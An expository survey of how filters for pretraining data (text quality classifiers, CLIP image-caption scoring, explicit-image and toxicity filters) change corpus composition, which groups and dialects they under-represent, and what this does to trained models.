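Here p_ref(x) is the probability of such a document in the reference set, and p_web(x) is its probability on the web. The curator ranks all pages by score and keeps the top fraction k.

Suppose step-by-step explanations make up 5% of the reference set and 0.5% of the web, while product descriptions make up 10% of the reference set and 20% of the web. The explanations score 5/(5 + 0.5), or 0.91, and the product descriptions score 10/(10 + 20), or 0.33. A strict cut-off would keep the explanations and drop the product descriptions, although the reference set contains twice as many product descriptions. The score depends on how common a kind of text is in the reference set relative to the web, so the filter can drop text that is common in the reference set if it is even more common on the web.

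FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, replaces the reference set with a language model's ratings. Penedo and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching at school. The prompt awards points for relevance to educational topics, coherence, suitability for the curriculum, and similarity to a textbook chapter. The researchers focused it on primary and middle school so that the ratings wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and applied it to all of FineWeb. They rounded its predictions to whole numbers and kept pages with 3 or more, which contain 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion.

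An educational classifier's score can depend heavily on a document's style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) took a post reviewing a chocolate and rose tea, which a classifier had scored at 0.52. They had a language model rewrite it in the style of Wikipedia without adding any facts. The new version, which had a heading about the preparation of "a notable cup of tea", scored 2.76. After rounding these scores to 1 and 3, FineWeb-Edu's rule would discard the original and keep the rewrite.

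Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used three classifiers to score 100,000 pages before and after rewriting. The average score rose with all three, from 1.19 to 1.49 for FineWeb-Edu. Between 5% and just over 7% of pages scored 2 or less before rewriting but passed a threshold of 3 afterward. Some of this increase is legitimate, since the rating prompt explicitly rewards a clear and coherent style. But when people rated 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points below a Llama model's, so the ratings used to train the classifiers may be too generous. The study did not train a language model on the pages that passed only after rewriting.

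### The good examples define quality

Developers have chosen very different examples of good text.

| Classifier | What counts as good | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | WebText, Wikipedia and books | A random sample that favours high scores |
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages a language model rates as useful for schools | Pages rated 3 or more, about 9% of FineWeb's tokens |
| DCLM | Instruction data and popular explanations on Reddit | The top 10% of pages |

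WebText consists of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, net upvotes), so GPT-3's quality standard partly reflects what Reddit users liked in the 2010s. DCLM's examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that most of these examples are question-and-answer text rather than encyclopedia or book prose.

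Li and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by training 7-billion-parameter models on the top 10% of the same pool, changing only the examples of good text that the classifier had learned from. The model scored 41.0 with DCLM's examples, averaged over 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 37.5 with an approximation of GPT-3's examples, 35.7 with Wikipedia alone, and 34.7 with a WebText-like set. These are large differences for a change that affects only the classifier. They also found that human judgements of quality were of little use in picking good training data, so in practice "quality" means whatever raises the benchmark score.

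The classifiers also disagree about individual pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a corpus from NVIDIA, compared the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier and a DCLM-based classifier rated as high quality. The two agreed on only 10% of these pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone chose 35.4%, and the DCLM-based one alone chose 54.4%. Two models trained on "high-quality web text" may therefore have learned from largely different pages.

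### Who and what the filters remove

Most research on how filtering disadvantages some groups has audited the data without training any models. C4 drops any page that contains a word on its list of forbidden words, many of them sexual, whatever the page is about. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues showed that this filter removed a disproportionate share of text in African American English.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted the documents in C4 written in this variety of English, which they call African American Language, with and without the word list. The list removed about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37% of those that a dialect classifier labelled as African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604). Sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the dialect's most common feature before filtering but much less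 prominent afterwards. A model trained on the filtered text would get fewer examples of the dialect, and those examples would be less typical of it.

These counts are rough. Annotators who speak African American Language checked samples from C4 and found features of the language in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rap artists, so some of the 37% is probably spam. The word list also removed many texts that the annotators considered stereotyped or unfit for a model to produce, though about a quarter of those left in C4 still seemed stereotyped to them.

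Classifiers show a similar preference. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal amounts of web text labelled as African American Language and as white mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 favoured the mainstream text. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which suggests that a filter's effect on a dialect is hard to guess from its reference set. FineWeb-Edu, the most strictly filtered corpus they examined, had the lowest share of African American Language, at 0.0009% of documents, compared with about 0.03% in FineWeb. Even RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, had only 0.18%, so most of the shortage probably arises before filtering, in what the crawlers collect.

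Other audits have examined how filters treat writers of different social positions. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter tended to give higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. In 2024, Li Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million pages on which people describe themselves or their organisations, and ran ten filters on the websites those pages came from. Some quality classifiers behaved like filters for particular topics, and language identification missed English from some parts of the world.

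The broadest recent comparison of filters, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), covers those meant to reduce harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now disclose less about these filters than they did a few years ago. They then ran seven filters on samples of an August 2024 crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed, by gender and by origin, where "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and certain minorities in the West.

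| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia examples | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, WebText-like examples | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters make vulnerable groups, and women above all, less visible in training data. The occupation these filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which wasn't among that group's five most common occupations in the sample. But the effect on the overall mixture is small: women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, and the paper's figures imply about 21.2% after the C4 word list. Quality classifiers have a larger effect in the opposite direction.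 With WebText-like examples, women's share of mentions rises to about 24.7%. So a pipeline with both kinds of filter might end up with a higher proportion of women than the raw crawl. The count includes only people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and doesn't measure how a filter treats a community or the way its members write.

Quality filters can't replace harm filters. Both quality classifiers kept a larger share of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful than of sentences overall. The WebText-like classifier, for instance, kept 69% of the flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences.

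Quality filters also change the mixture of topics. Penedo and colleagues grouped samples of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu into topics and compared their sizes. The educational classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu increased the share of text about education, history, culture and politics, and reduced the share about business, entertainment, travel and property. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig and colleagues sorted pages by topic and format and found that different quality filters produce different mixtures of both. They also trained models and found that deliberately adjusting the mixture improved results, even when a quality filter had already selected the text.

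Filtering can also change which words are associated with each other. In FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues found "woman" associated with words like "love", "dating" and "family", and "Jewish" and "Christian" with online dating. In FineWeb-Edu, "woman" was associated with "pregnancy", "cancer" and "mother", and "man" with "war" and "king". The educational filter removed many dating sites, but the remaining associations were typical of health pages and history lessons.

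### What changes in the trained model

Few researchers have trained matched models with and without a quality filter and then tested them on dialects or topics instead of benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues did so on a small scale, comparing 1.71-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether they had trained on FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. They measured the models' perplexity on many kinds of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

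| Text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |
| Tweets, white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Wikipedia, sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Wikipedia, mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |

The educational filter made the model better at predicting Wikipedia articles on mathematics and science and worse at predicting those on sport and entertainment. These articles all share Wikipedia's style, so the filter's bias toward certain topics does affect what the model learns.

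The evidence on dialect is less clear. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.3 on African American tweets and 2.0 on white-aligned tweets. Most of the increase seems to come from losing informal writing in general, with a smaller additional effect for African American English. Higher perplexity also doesn't show that the model has lost the dialect as a category, since it might still distinguish the dialect easily even if it predicts the next word poorly.

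### Better scores without better predictions of good text

Quality filters are usually said to work by making web text more like the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered at different levels of strictness. With most reference sets, stricter filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The researchers also measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on the reference set. As filtering became stricter, this loss fell and then rose for every reference set except ARC-Easy. For two of these sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

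If a model fits its training data perfectly, its average loss on the reference set is

loss = H(ref) + KL(ref ‖ filtered)

H(ref) measures how unpredictable the reference text is, so it doesn't depend on the filter. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the filtered data differs from the reference text. A rising loss therefore suggests that strict filtering moves the training data away from the reference text.

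The scoring rule explains how this can happen. In the earlier example, a strict filter keeps step-by-step explanations and drops product descriptions. The resulting model gets better at explanations, which resemble exam questions, but worse at product descriptions, which make up a larger part of the reference set. Its benchmark score rises even though its average loss on the reference set increases.

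Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They divided one reference set into ten parts by the classifier's scores. As the filter became stricter, the model's loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also the closest to ARC-Easy in an embedding space. When they instead sampled web text to match a whole reference set of instructions and answers, the model predicted that set better but did worse on ARC-Easy.

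In another experiment, the reference set was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on web text selected by a classifier using the same set reached 53.8%. Training on more "good" text would therefore not have been better than training on the filtered web text.

They also tested whether the classifier's score measures quality in the ordinary sense. If one dataset is a cleaner version of another, a model trained on it might learn faster and even predict the messier text better. This mostly happened when they made text worse by shuffling its words. It didn't happen when they compared text with different classifier scores, where models did best on text that scored similarly to their training data. The classifier seems to sort text largely by style and subject, which fits the tea review example.

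### The case for filtering

The argument for these filters is that they produce better models for the same amount of computation. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM, and it scored 64% on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. The best earlier model with open data scored 6.6 points less and took more computation to train. Averaged over 53 tasks, the DCLM model scored similarly to Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, compared with 33% and 46% for models of the same size and training length trained on FineWeb.

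These gains extend beyond English and exam questions. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models did better after several passes over a small, strictly filtered set than after one pass over a larger, looser one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared classifiers by how well models trained on the text they selected predict general web text. Its own classifier made training 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's did. A small developer who forgoes filtering may produce a model that is worse for everyone, including speakers of the dialects that filters tend to remove.

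The weak point of this reply is the choice of tests. Deas and colleagues note that the benchmarks used to guide curation are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a filter can remove nearly all of it without lowering a model's score. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relied on academic benchmarks, and Li and colleagues list fairness and languages other than English among the things DCLM still needs to cover.

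According to *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), Google's GLaM and PaLM models also trained on some low-scoring pages, to limit the effect of the classifier's biases. Looser filtering probably lowers performance, though. When Li and colleagues kept the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10%, their model's average score fell from 41.0 to 38.7.

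## Filtering images and their captions

Curators can check whether a caption describes its picture, which they can't do with plain text alone. Billions of pairs are too many to check by hand, so curators usually use a model that has already learned to match images with captions. The new model's training data therefore depends on what the earlier model could recognise.

### Scoring the match

Curators collect images and their captions from web pages, using each image's alt-text as its caption. Alt-text is a description meant for screen readers and for cases where the image fails to load, and much of it is poor. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text had something uninformative, such as "blank". Website owners also write alt-text to improve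 search rankings, so a photograph of a stove may come with a string of brand names.

The standard remedy uses CLIP, the OpenAI model that gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. The curator computes both embeddings and takes their cosine similarity:

score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the image's embedding and v is the caption's. The product u · v multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The curator drops every pair that scores below a threshold.

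Most web pairs score far below 1. The threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million pairs, and 0.28 for English captions in its larger successor, LAION-5B. DataComp, a research benchmark for methods of filtering captioned images, starts from a pool of 12.8 billion pairs called CommonPool. Its standard CLIP filter keeps the top 30%, a threshold of 0.281 with a small CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one. Hong and colleagues point out that these thresholds were chosen to improve results on tests such as zero-shot classification of ImageNet.

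The filter does improve those results, since a wrong caption pulls an image's embedding towards something unrelated during training.

### How a gap passes from one model to the next

The threshold removes image-caption pairs that score low because the caption is wrong. It also removes correctly captioned pairs that score low because the filtering model was trained on too few examples of what the image shows.

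Suppose a pool contains 9,000 photographs of gas stoves and 1,000 of clay wood-burning stoves, all with accurate captions. The filtering model was trained on few images of clay stoves, so it gives those photographs and their captions an average score of 0.22, compared with 0.26 for gas stoves. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04.

| Threshold | Gas stoves kept | Clay stoves kept | Clay stoves' share |
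|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 5,388 | 227 | 4.0% |
| 0.28 | 2,777 | 67 | 2.3% |

A difference of 0.04 in the average score cuts the clay stoves' share by more than half, even though none of their captions was wrong. A stricter threshold makes the imbalance worse, because proportionally fewer clay stoves score that high. The clay stoves that remain are also the ones the old model recognized most easily, perhaps those in kitchens that look like the kitchens with gas stoves.

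The next model therefore trains on fewer and less varied images of clay stoves. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of frequency, as Udandarao and colleagues found across concepts, the model will recognise them less well. If its developers then use it to filter another dataset, the gap could widen again.

### What CLIP removes from a web pool

Hong and colleagues measured such differences in real data. They applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million pairs sampled from CommonPool and compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter keeps. The overall pass rate was 30%.

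Pass rates varied widely by language. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample and 48% of them passed, which implies that English grew to about 57% of the filtered data. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. Spanish, Dutch, French and other Western European languages had the next highest pass rates, and languages that were rarer in the pool tended to have lower ones. Websites with country domains from outside the West also lost more of their pairs. Part of that gap comes from language, since it shrank, and for some countries disappeared, when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions.

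To study people, the researchers ran commercial face-analysis software on 100,000 images and kept the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female. Among the images that passed the filter, the difference was 63.9%. The pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for male faces, a relative difference of about 15% because both rates were below 30%. Female faces passed more often among the young, while male faces passed more often above the age of 20.

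Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases in which a filter removes more from groups that are already rare. Their results on race only partly fit this pattern. Images that CLIP's embeddings placed closest to reference photographs of white people made up two-thirds of the sample, yet they passed the filter less often than those closest to photographs of Latino or Black people. Images closest to photographs of Asian people passed least often.

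Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" also passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms, although nobody trained CLIP to detect offensive text. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also mentioned men, and captions with "queen" or "girl" if they also mentioned women. These associations would therefore be more common in a model's training data after filtering than on the raw web.

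The audit has two main weaknesses. First, it identifies groups using software and word lists, which make mistakes. For example, the researchers discarded the words "black" and "white" after finding that they mostly described clothes. Second, a low pass rate doesn't prove that CLIP handles a group badly, because websites about that group may have worse alt-text. Hong and colleagues also trained no models, so evidence about the effect on a finished model has to come from other studies.

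### English captions and the rest of the world

Many developers go further than CLIP's preference for English and drop all captions in other languages. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this by training SigLIP models, which are related to CLIP but have a different training objective, on three versions of a large Google web dataset. The first version contained only pairs with English captions, and the second contained pairs in all languages. The third had the same images as the second, but with every caption machine-translated into English, to separate the effect of the images from the effect of the languages. The researchers trained three models per version, each on 10 billion pairs.

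The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household items in 63 countries | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Country where a photograph was taken | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

The English-only models sometimes labelled a landmark as a similar one in an English-speaking country. One labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. The household items come from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes with known incomes. The English-only model was right on 29.9% of photographs from homes with less than $200 a month, compared with 62.4% of those from the richest homes. Training on the translated data narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points.

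The last row of the table comes from a linear probe that Pouget and colleagues fitted to the image embeddings of at most 25 photographs per country, without captions. The probe was 13 points better at identifying where a photograph was taken when the embeddings were trained on worldwide data, which shows that the English filter changed the image embeddings themselves.

Results on ImageNet moved in the opposite direction, so a developer who judged the datasets by ImageNet would choose the English filter and miss its drawbacks. A multilingual test might not reveal them either. On Crossmodal-3600, a set of photographs with captions in 36 languages, the three versions did not differ significantly when the captions were in English. Pouget and colleagues looked at the photographs and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 images from the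 Arab world, 12 showed cars.

The two goals conflict less than the table suggests. A model trained on a mixture of five parts English-only data to one part translated data scored 46.4% on landmarks and 70.3% on ImageNet, a gain of more than two points on landmarks with almost no loss on ImageNet. The order of training also mattered. A model trained on the translated data for the first five-sixths of training and on English-only pairs for the rest reached 45.9% on landmarks and 70.3% on ImageNet. It lost most of the translated data's advantage on landmarks, which suggests that the data used last in training has an outsized influence.

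### Separating language from the match score

Curators usually apply an English-only filter and a CLIP filter together, so it is hard to tell which one causes the damage. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) separated the two filters' effects by training models of the same size on three English datasets of 5 billion pairs each. They selected the first dataset with CLIP, the second with a classifier they had trained on web data to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, and the third at random.

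The CLIP-filtered data gave the best results on tests such as ImageNet, but both filtered datasets gave worse results than the random sample on tests of cultural diversity, such as Dollar Street and landmarks. Language can't explain the difference, since all three datasets were in English. The classifier was trained on multilingual web data, so replacing CLIP with a filter trained on data from more of the world doesn't seem to be enough. Pouget and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They used a match filter trained on worldwide data to drop about 60% of their pairs, and the English-only version still did worse outside the West.

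Filtering also reduces the number of different pairs a model sees, which hurts its performance most on rare things. Wang and colleagues compared one pass over 100 billion unfiltered pairs with ten passes over a random 10 billion of them, which takes the same computation. With the larger set, a probe's accuracy at naming the country of a Dollar Street photograph rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. In the largest model they trained, the error rate on ImageNet barely changed, falling from 25.6% to 24.9%.

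Leaving the data unfiltered doesn't make it balanced, however. When these researchers had their models label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female", the models labeled about 85% of them "male", and ten times as much data made no difference. Seven less common languages, including Telugu and Swahili, together made up only 0.8% of the raw pairs. Raising each to 1% improved results in those languages considerably and slightly lowered results in the others.

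Multilingual models used to do worse than English-only ones on English tests, which gave developers a practical reason to filter by language, but that reason has become weaker. In *Meta CLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model trained on image-caption pairs from the whole web. They balance the data using lists of concepts instead of filtering it with another model. They report that the largest version beats its English-only counterpart by 0.8% on ImageNet and set records on several multilingual tests. The worldwide dataset is larger as well as more varied, and a longer training run could produce a difference that small, so the result shows that a model can include other languages without losing accuracy in English, but not that those languages caused the gain. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports a multilingual model that scores 74.0% on ImageNet, against 72.8% for an English-only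 model of similar size, but the two also differ in how they were trained.

### The explicit-image filter for DALL·E 2

Some filters use only the image to remove the kinds of pictures the developer doesn't want a model to produce. DALL·E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* gives a rare account of such a filter, its side effect and an attempt to fix it.

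OpenAI wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Its researchers wrote a description of each category, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained classifiers. To improve the classifiers, they asked people to label images that a classifier had flagged, most of which turned out to be harmless. They also had people label images that closely resembled known examples a classifier tended to miss.

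The researchers then set the thresholds to catch nearly all unwanted images, even though this meant losing many harmless ones. They reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break any rule.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings. One copy trained on the raw data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But it also drew men almost exclusively when given the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered model drew more men than women.

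OpenAI suggested two causes. The web may show women in sexualised poses more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased and flagged harmless images of women too readily. After filtering, the frequency of "woman" in the captions fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, which confirmed that the filters had affected the sexes unequally.

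These drops seem too small to explain the change in the generated images of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. Perhaps the filters removed an unusually large share of the women in office settings, or perhaps the model exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI gave no counts of the generated images, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, this was a controlled comparison of two trained models.

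### Repairing the balance with weights

OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more influence instead of putting the removed ones back. Its post illustrates this with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. If training then counts the error on each dog image twice, the model learns as though the two were equally common again.

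To do this without listing every affected group by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets. For each image x, the classifier estimates the probability that it came from one or the other. The weight is the ratio of the two:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the example with pets, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so their weight is (1/2)/(1/3), or 1.5. The weight for cats is (1/2)/(2/3), or 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the equal shares they had in the unfiltered data.

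OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak, using a linear probe on a small CLIP model. The filter removed some images completely and left the others alone, so every surviving image is more common in the filtered data by exactly the same factor. A perfect classifier would give all the survivors the same weight and correct nothing. A weak one detects only changes in broad groups, such as pictures of women becoming less common after filtering. The correction therefore works only for groups that a linear probe can easily distinguish using CLIP's embeddings.

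After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its outputs on the known problem prompts came much closer to those of the unfiltered model. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved back towards their original frequencies.

The weights were meant to match the unfiltered model, which already drew more men than women as chief executives, so they didn't correct that imbalance. They also couldn't restore lost variety, because if a filter removes every image of some kind, there are none left to weight.

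For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). By default, DALL·E 3 tended to show people who looked white, female and young. OpenAI dealt with this mainly by having ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts to describe more varied people. Because OpenAI changed other data and methods at the same time, nobody can say how much of this tendency came from the looser filters.

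### Choosing images that contain text

Filtering can also give a model a new ability. Models trained only on images, such as the DINO family, have usually been poor at reading text in pictures, and many researchers assumed they needed captions to learn it. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the cause was instead the choice of training images.

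Fan and colleagues started with 2 billion web images from MetaCLIP, a dataset built for training CLIP models, and ignored the captions. They used a small vision-language model (one that takes both images and text as input) to create two filtered sets. One kept every image containing any text, which was 50.3% of the total. The other kept only images with charts, tables or documents, which were 1.3%. They trained a 2-billion-parameter image model on each set, using 2 billion images in total for every model, counting repeats. The model with the smallest set was therefore trained on each image about 77 times.

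To test the models, the researchers connected each frozen image encoder to the same Llama 3 language model, trained each combination in the same way and asked it questions about pictures. The table gives average scores on four groups of tests, with a CLIP model of the same size for comparison.

| Training data | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Visual detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72.8 | 47.1 | 26.8 | 56.4 |
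| Images with any text | 73.0 | 51.7 | 33.2 | 55.6 |
| Charts, tables and documents | 70.7 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 56.2 |
| CLIP, all images with captions | 72.2 | 48.8 | 36.1 | 55.0 |

On questions about text and charts, the model trained on 1.3% of the images gained 13.6 points and overtook CLIP, which had learned from captions. Its score on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, rose from 23.3 to 47.5. It lost 2.1 points on general questions, a surprisingly small loss for a model that saw mostly charts and documents, although the language model's own knowledge may have helped there.

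Text in images can be a problem for CLIP itself. If a caption repeats the title printed on a magazine cover, CLIP can learn to pair the two by reading, without learning what the rest of the picture shows. *T-MARS* (2023) describes a filter that removes pairs in which only the text in the image corresponds to the caption. The discarded images include book covers, logos and worksheets. Many are the kind of image that Fan and colleagues' light filter keeps. Such images are better training data for a model meant to read text than for one meant to recognise objects.

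### Changing all the data at once

The largest effect in a recent controlled comparison comes from *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), by DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a stake in the result. Its researchers trained vision-language models on either about 10 million public examples or a curated version of the same collection, keeping the architecture, training recipe and computation fixed. For models with 2 billion parameters, curation raised the average score on 20 public tests by 11.7 points.

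The company also removed duplicates, changed the mixture and added synthetic examples, some written for particular skills, so this isn't the effect of filtering alone. On the 11 tests whose formats had guided these choices, the average gain was 15.4 points, but it fell to 4.8 when the researchers left out four tests of locating objects in a picture. On the nine tests that hadn't guided the curation, the average gain was 7.2 points, which is probably the fairest single estimate.

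Both models started with the same image encoder, a version of SigLIP 2, and training adjusted the language model and the layers that connect it to the encoder. The improvement therefore seems to come more from better use of the encoder's existing visual categories than from new ones.

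## Removing a subject on purpose

Quality filters and image-caption filters remove some material on certain subjects as a side effect. Developers also remove subjects deliberately, most often hateful text or information that could help someone build a weapon. They expect that a model won't produce what it wasn't trained on. Several teams have tested this by training models with and without a subject in the data. Some of the models trained without it learned almost nothing about it, while others learned a poorer version or learned it anyway from the remaining data.

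### Producing toxic text and recognising it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) reported the first large set of controlled experiments in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently curated versions of two corpora, C4 and the Pile, which mixes 22 sources ranging from books to computer code. To find toxic documents, they used the Perspective API, a tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be obscene, insulting or threatening. They dropped every document that scored above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 to 0.3.

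Models trained on more strictly filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity, even though Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned each model on labelled examples before testing it. On every recognition test, the best model was trained on data from an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

Filtering C4 for toxicity also affected unrelated tasks. The strictest filter kept 61% of the data and lowered average scores on question answering by 2.7%. This loss may be due to the smaller dataset rather than the removal of toxic text, but removing data did not always lower scores. The inverse filter, which removed the least toxic text, cut about 8% of the data and raised the average by 1.7%.

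Deleting a whole source produced the same trade-off. Removing books, which made up about 7% of the Pile, reduced a model's toxic output by roughly 6% and its ability to recognise toxicity by roughly 1%. The books contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources, but also well-edited prose that helped with other tasks.

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before any safety training, but a model that has read more toxic text might be easier to correct in post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

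### Measuring how entangled a feature is

Li and colleagues reasoned from superposition that if toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction might overlap heavily with the directions of more common features, so suppressing toxicity would disturb those features too.

Li and colleagues first tested this in a toy transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind most language models. It had four layers and represented each symbol with four numbers. Its training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, which are rules for moving from one symbol to the next. The chains used the same four symbols but different rules, and each could produce four distinct sequences. The researchers counted each sequence as a feature, so the network had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. They made one chain rarer than the others, varied its share of the data, and trained the network ten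 times on each mixture.

To find a feature's direction, they fitted probes and used the probe weights, scaled to a length of 1. The entanglement of feature i is its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every j other than i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of the two features. Because both have length 1, their dot product is the cosine similarity between them. A feature has an entanglement of 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions also lie on one line. For example, if "polite" points exactly away from "rude", changing one always changes the other.

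Suppose a model represents toxicity as the direction (1, 0) and slang as the direction (0.8, 0.6), so their overlap, or dot product, is 0.8. A developer who moves an embedding one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from slang, so the model would avoid harmless slang too. If the overlap were 0.1, the same correction would barely affect slang.

Some overlap is unavoidable. For N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

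√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

With 12 directions in four dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43, and only a perfectly even arrangement reaches it. In the trained networks, the well-represented features had an average entanglement of around 0.8. The rare chain's features were more entangled, but their entanglement dropped sharply toward that average as their share of the data grew.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

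To test the idea on a real language model, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B on C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussions. They varied 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models on each mixture. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier experiment, where stricter filtering left less text of any kind. The total amount of training text therefore increased with 4chan's share, from about 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion.

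As the share of 4chan text rose, the models became steadily better at detecting toxic statements. A moderate amount also improved their scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. 4chan differs from C4 in its slang, format and subjects as well as its toxicity, so some of these gains may come from more varied training data.

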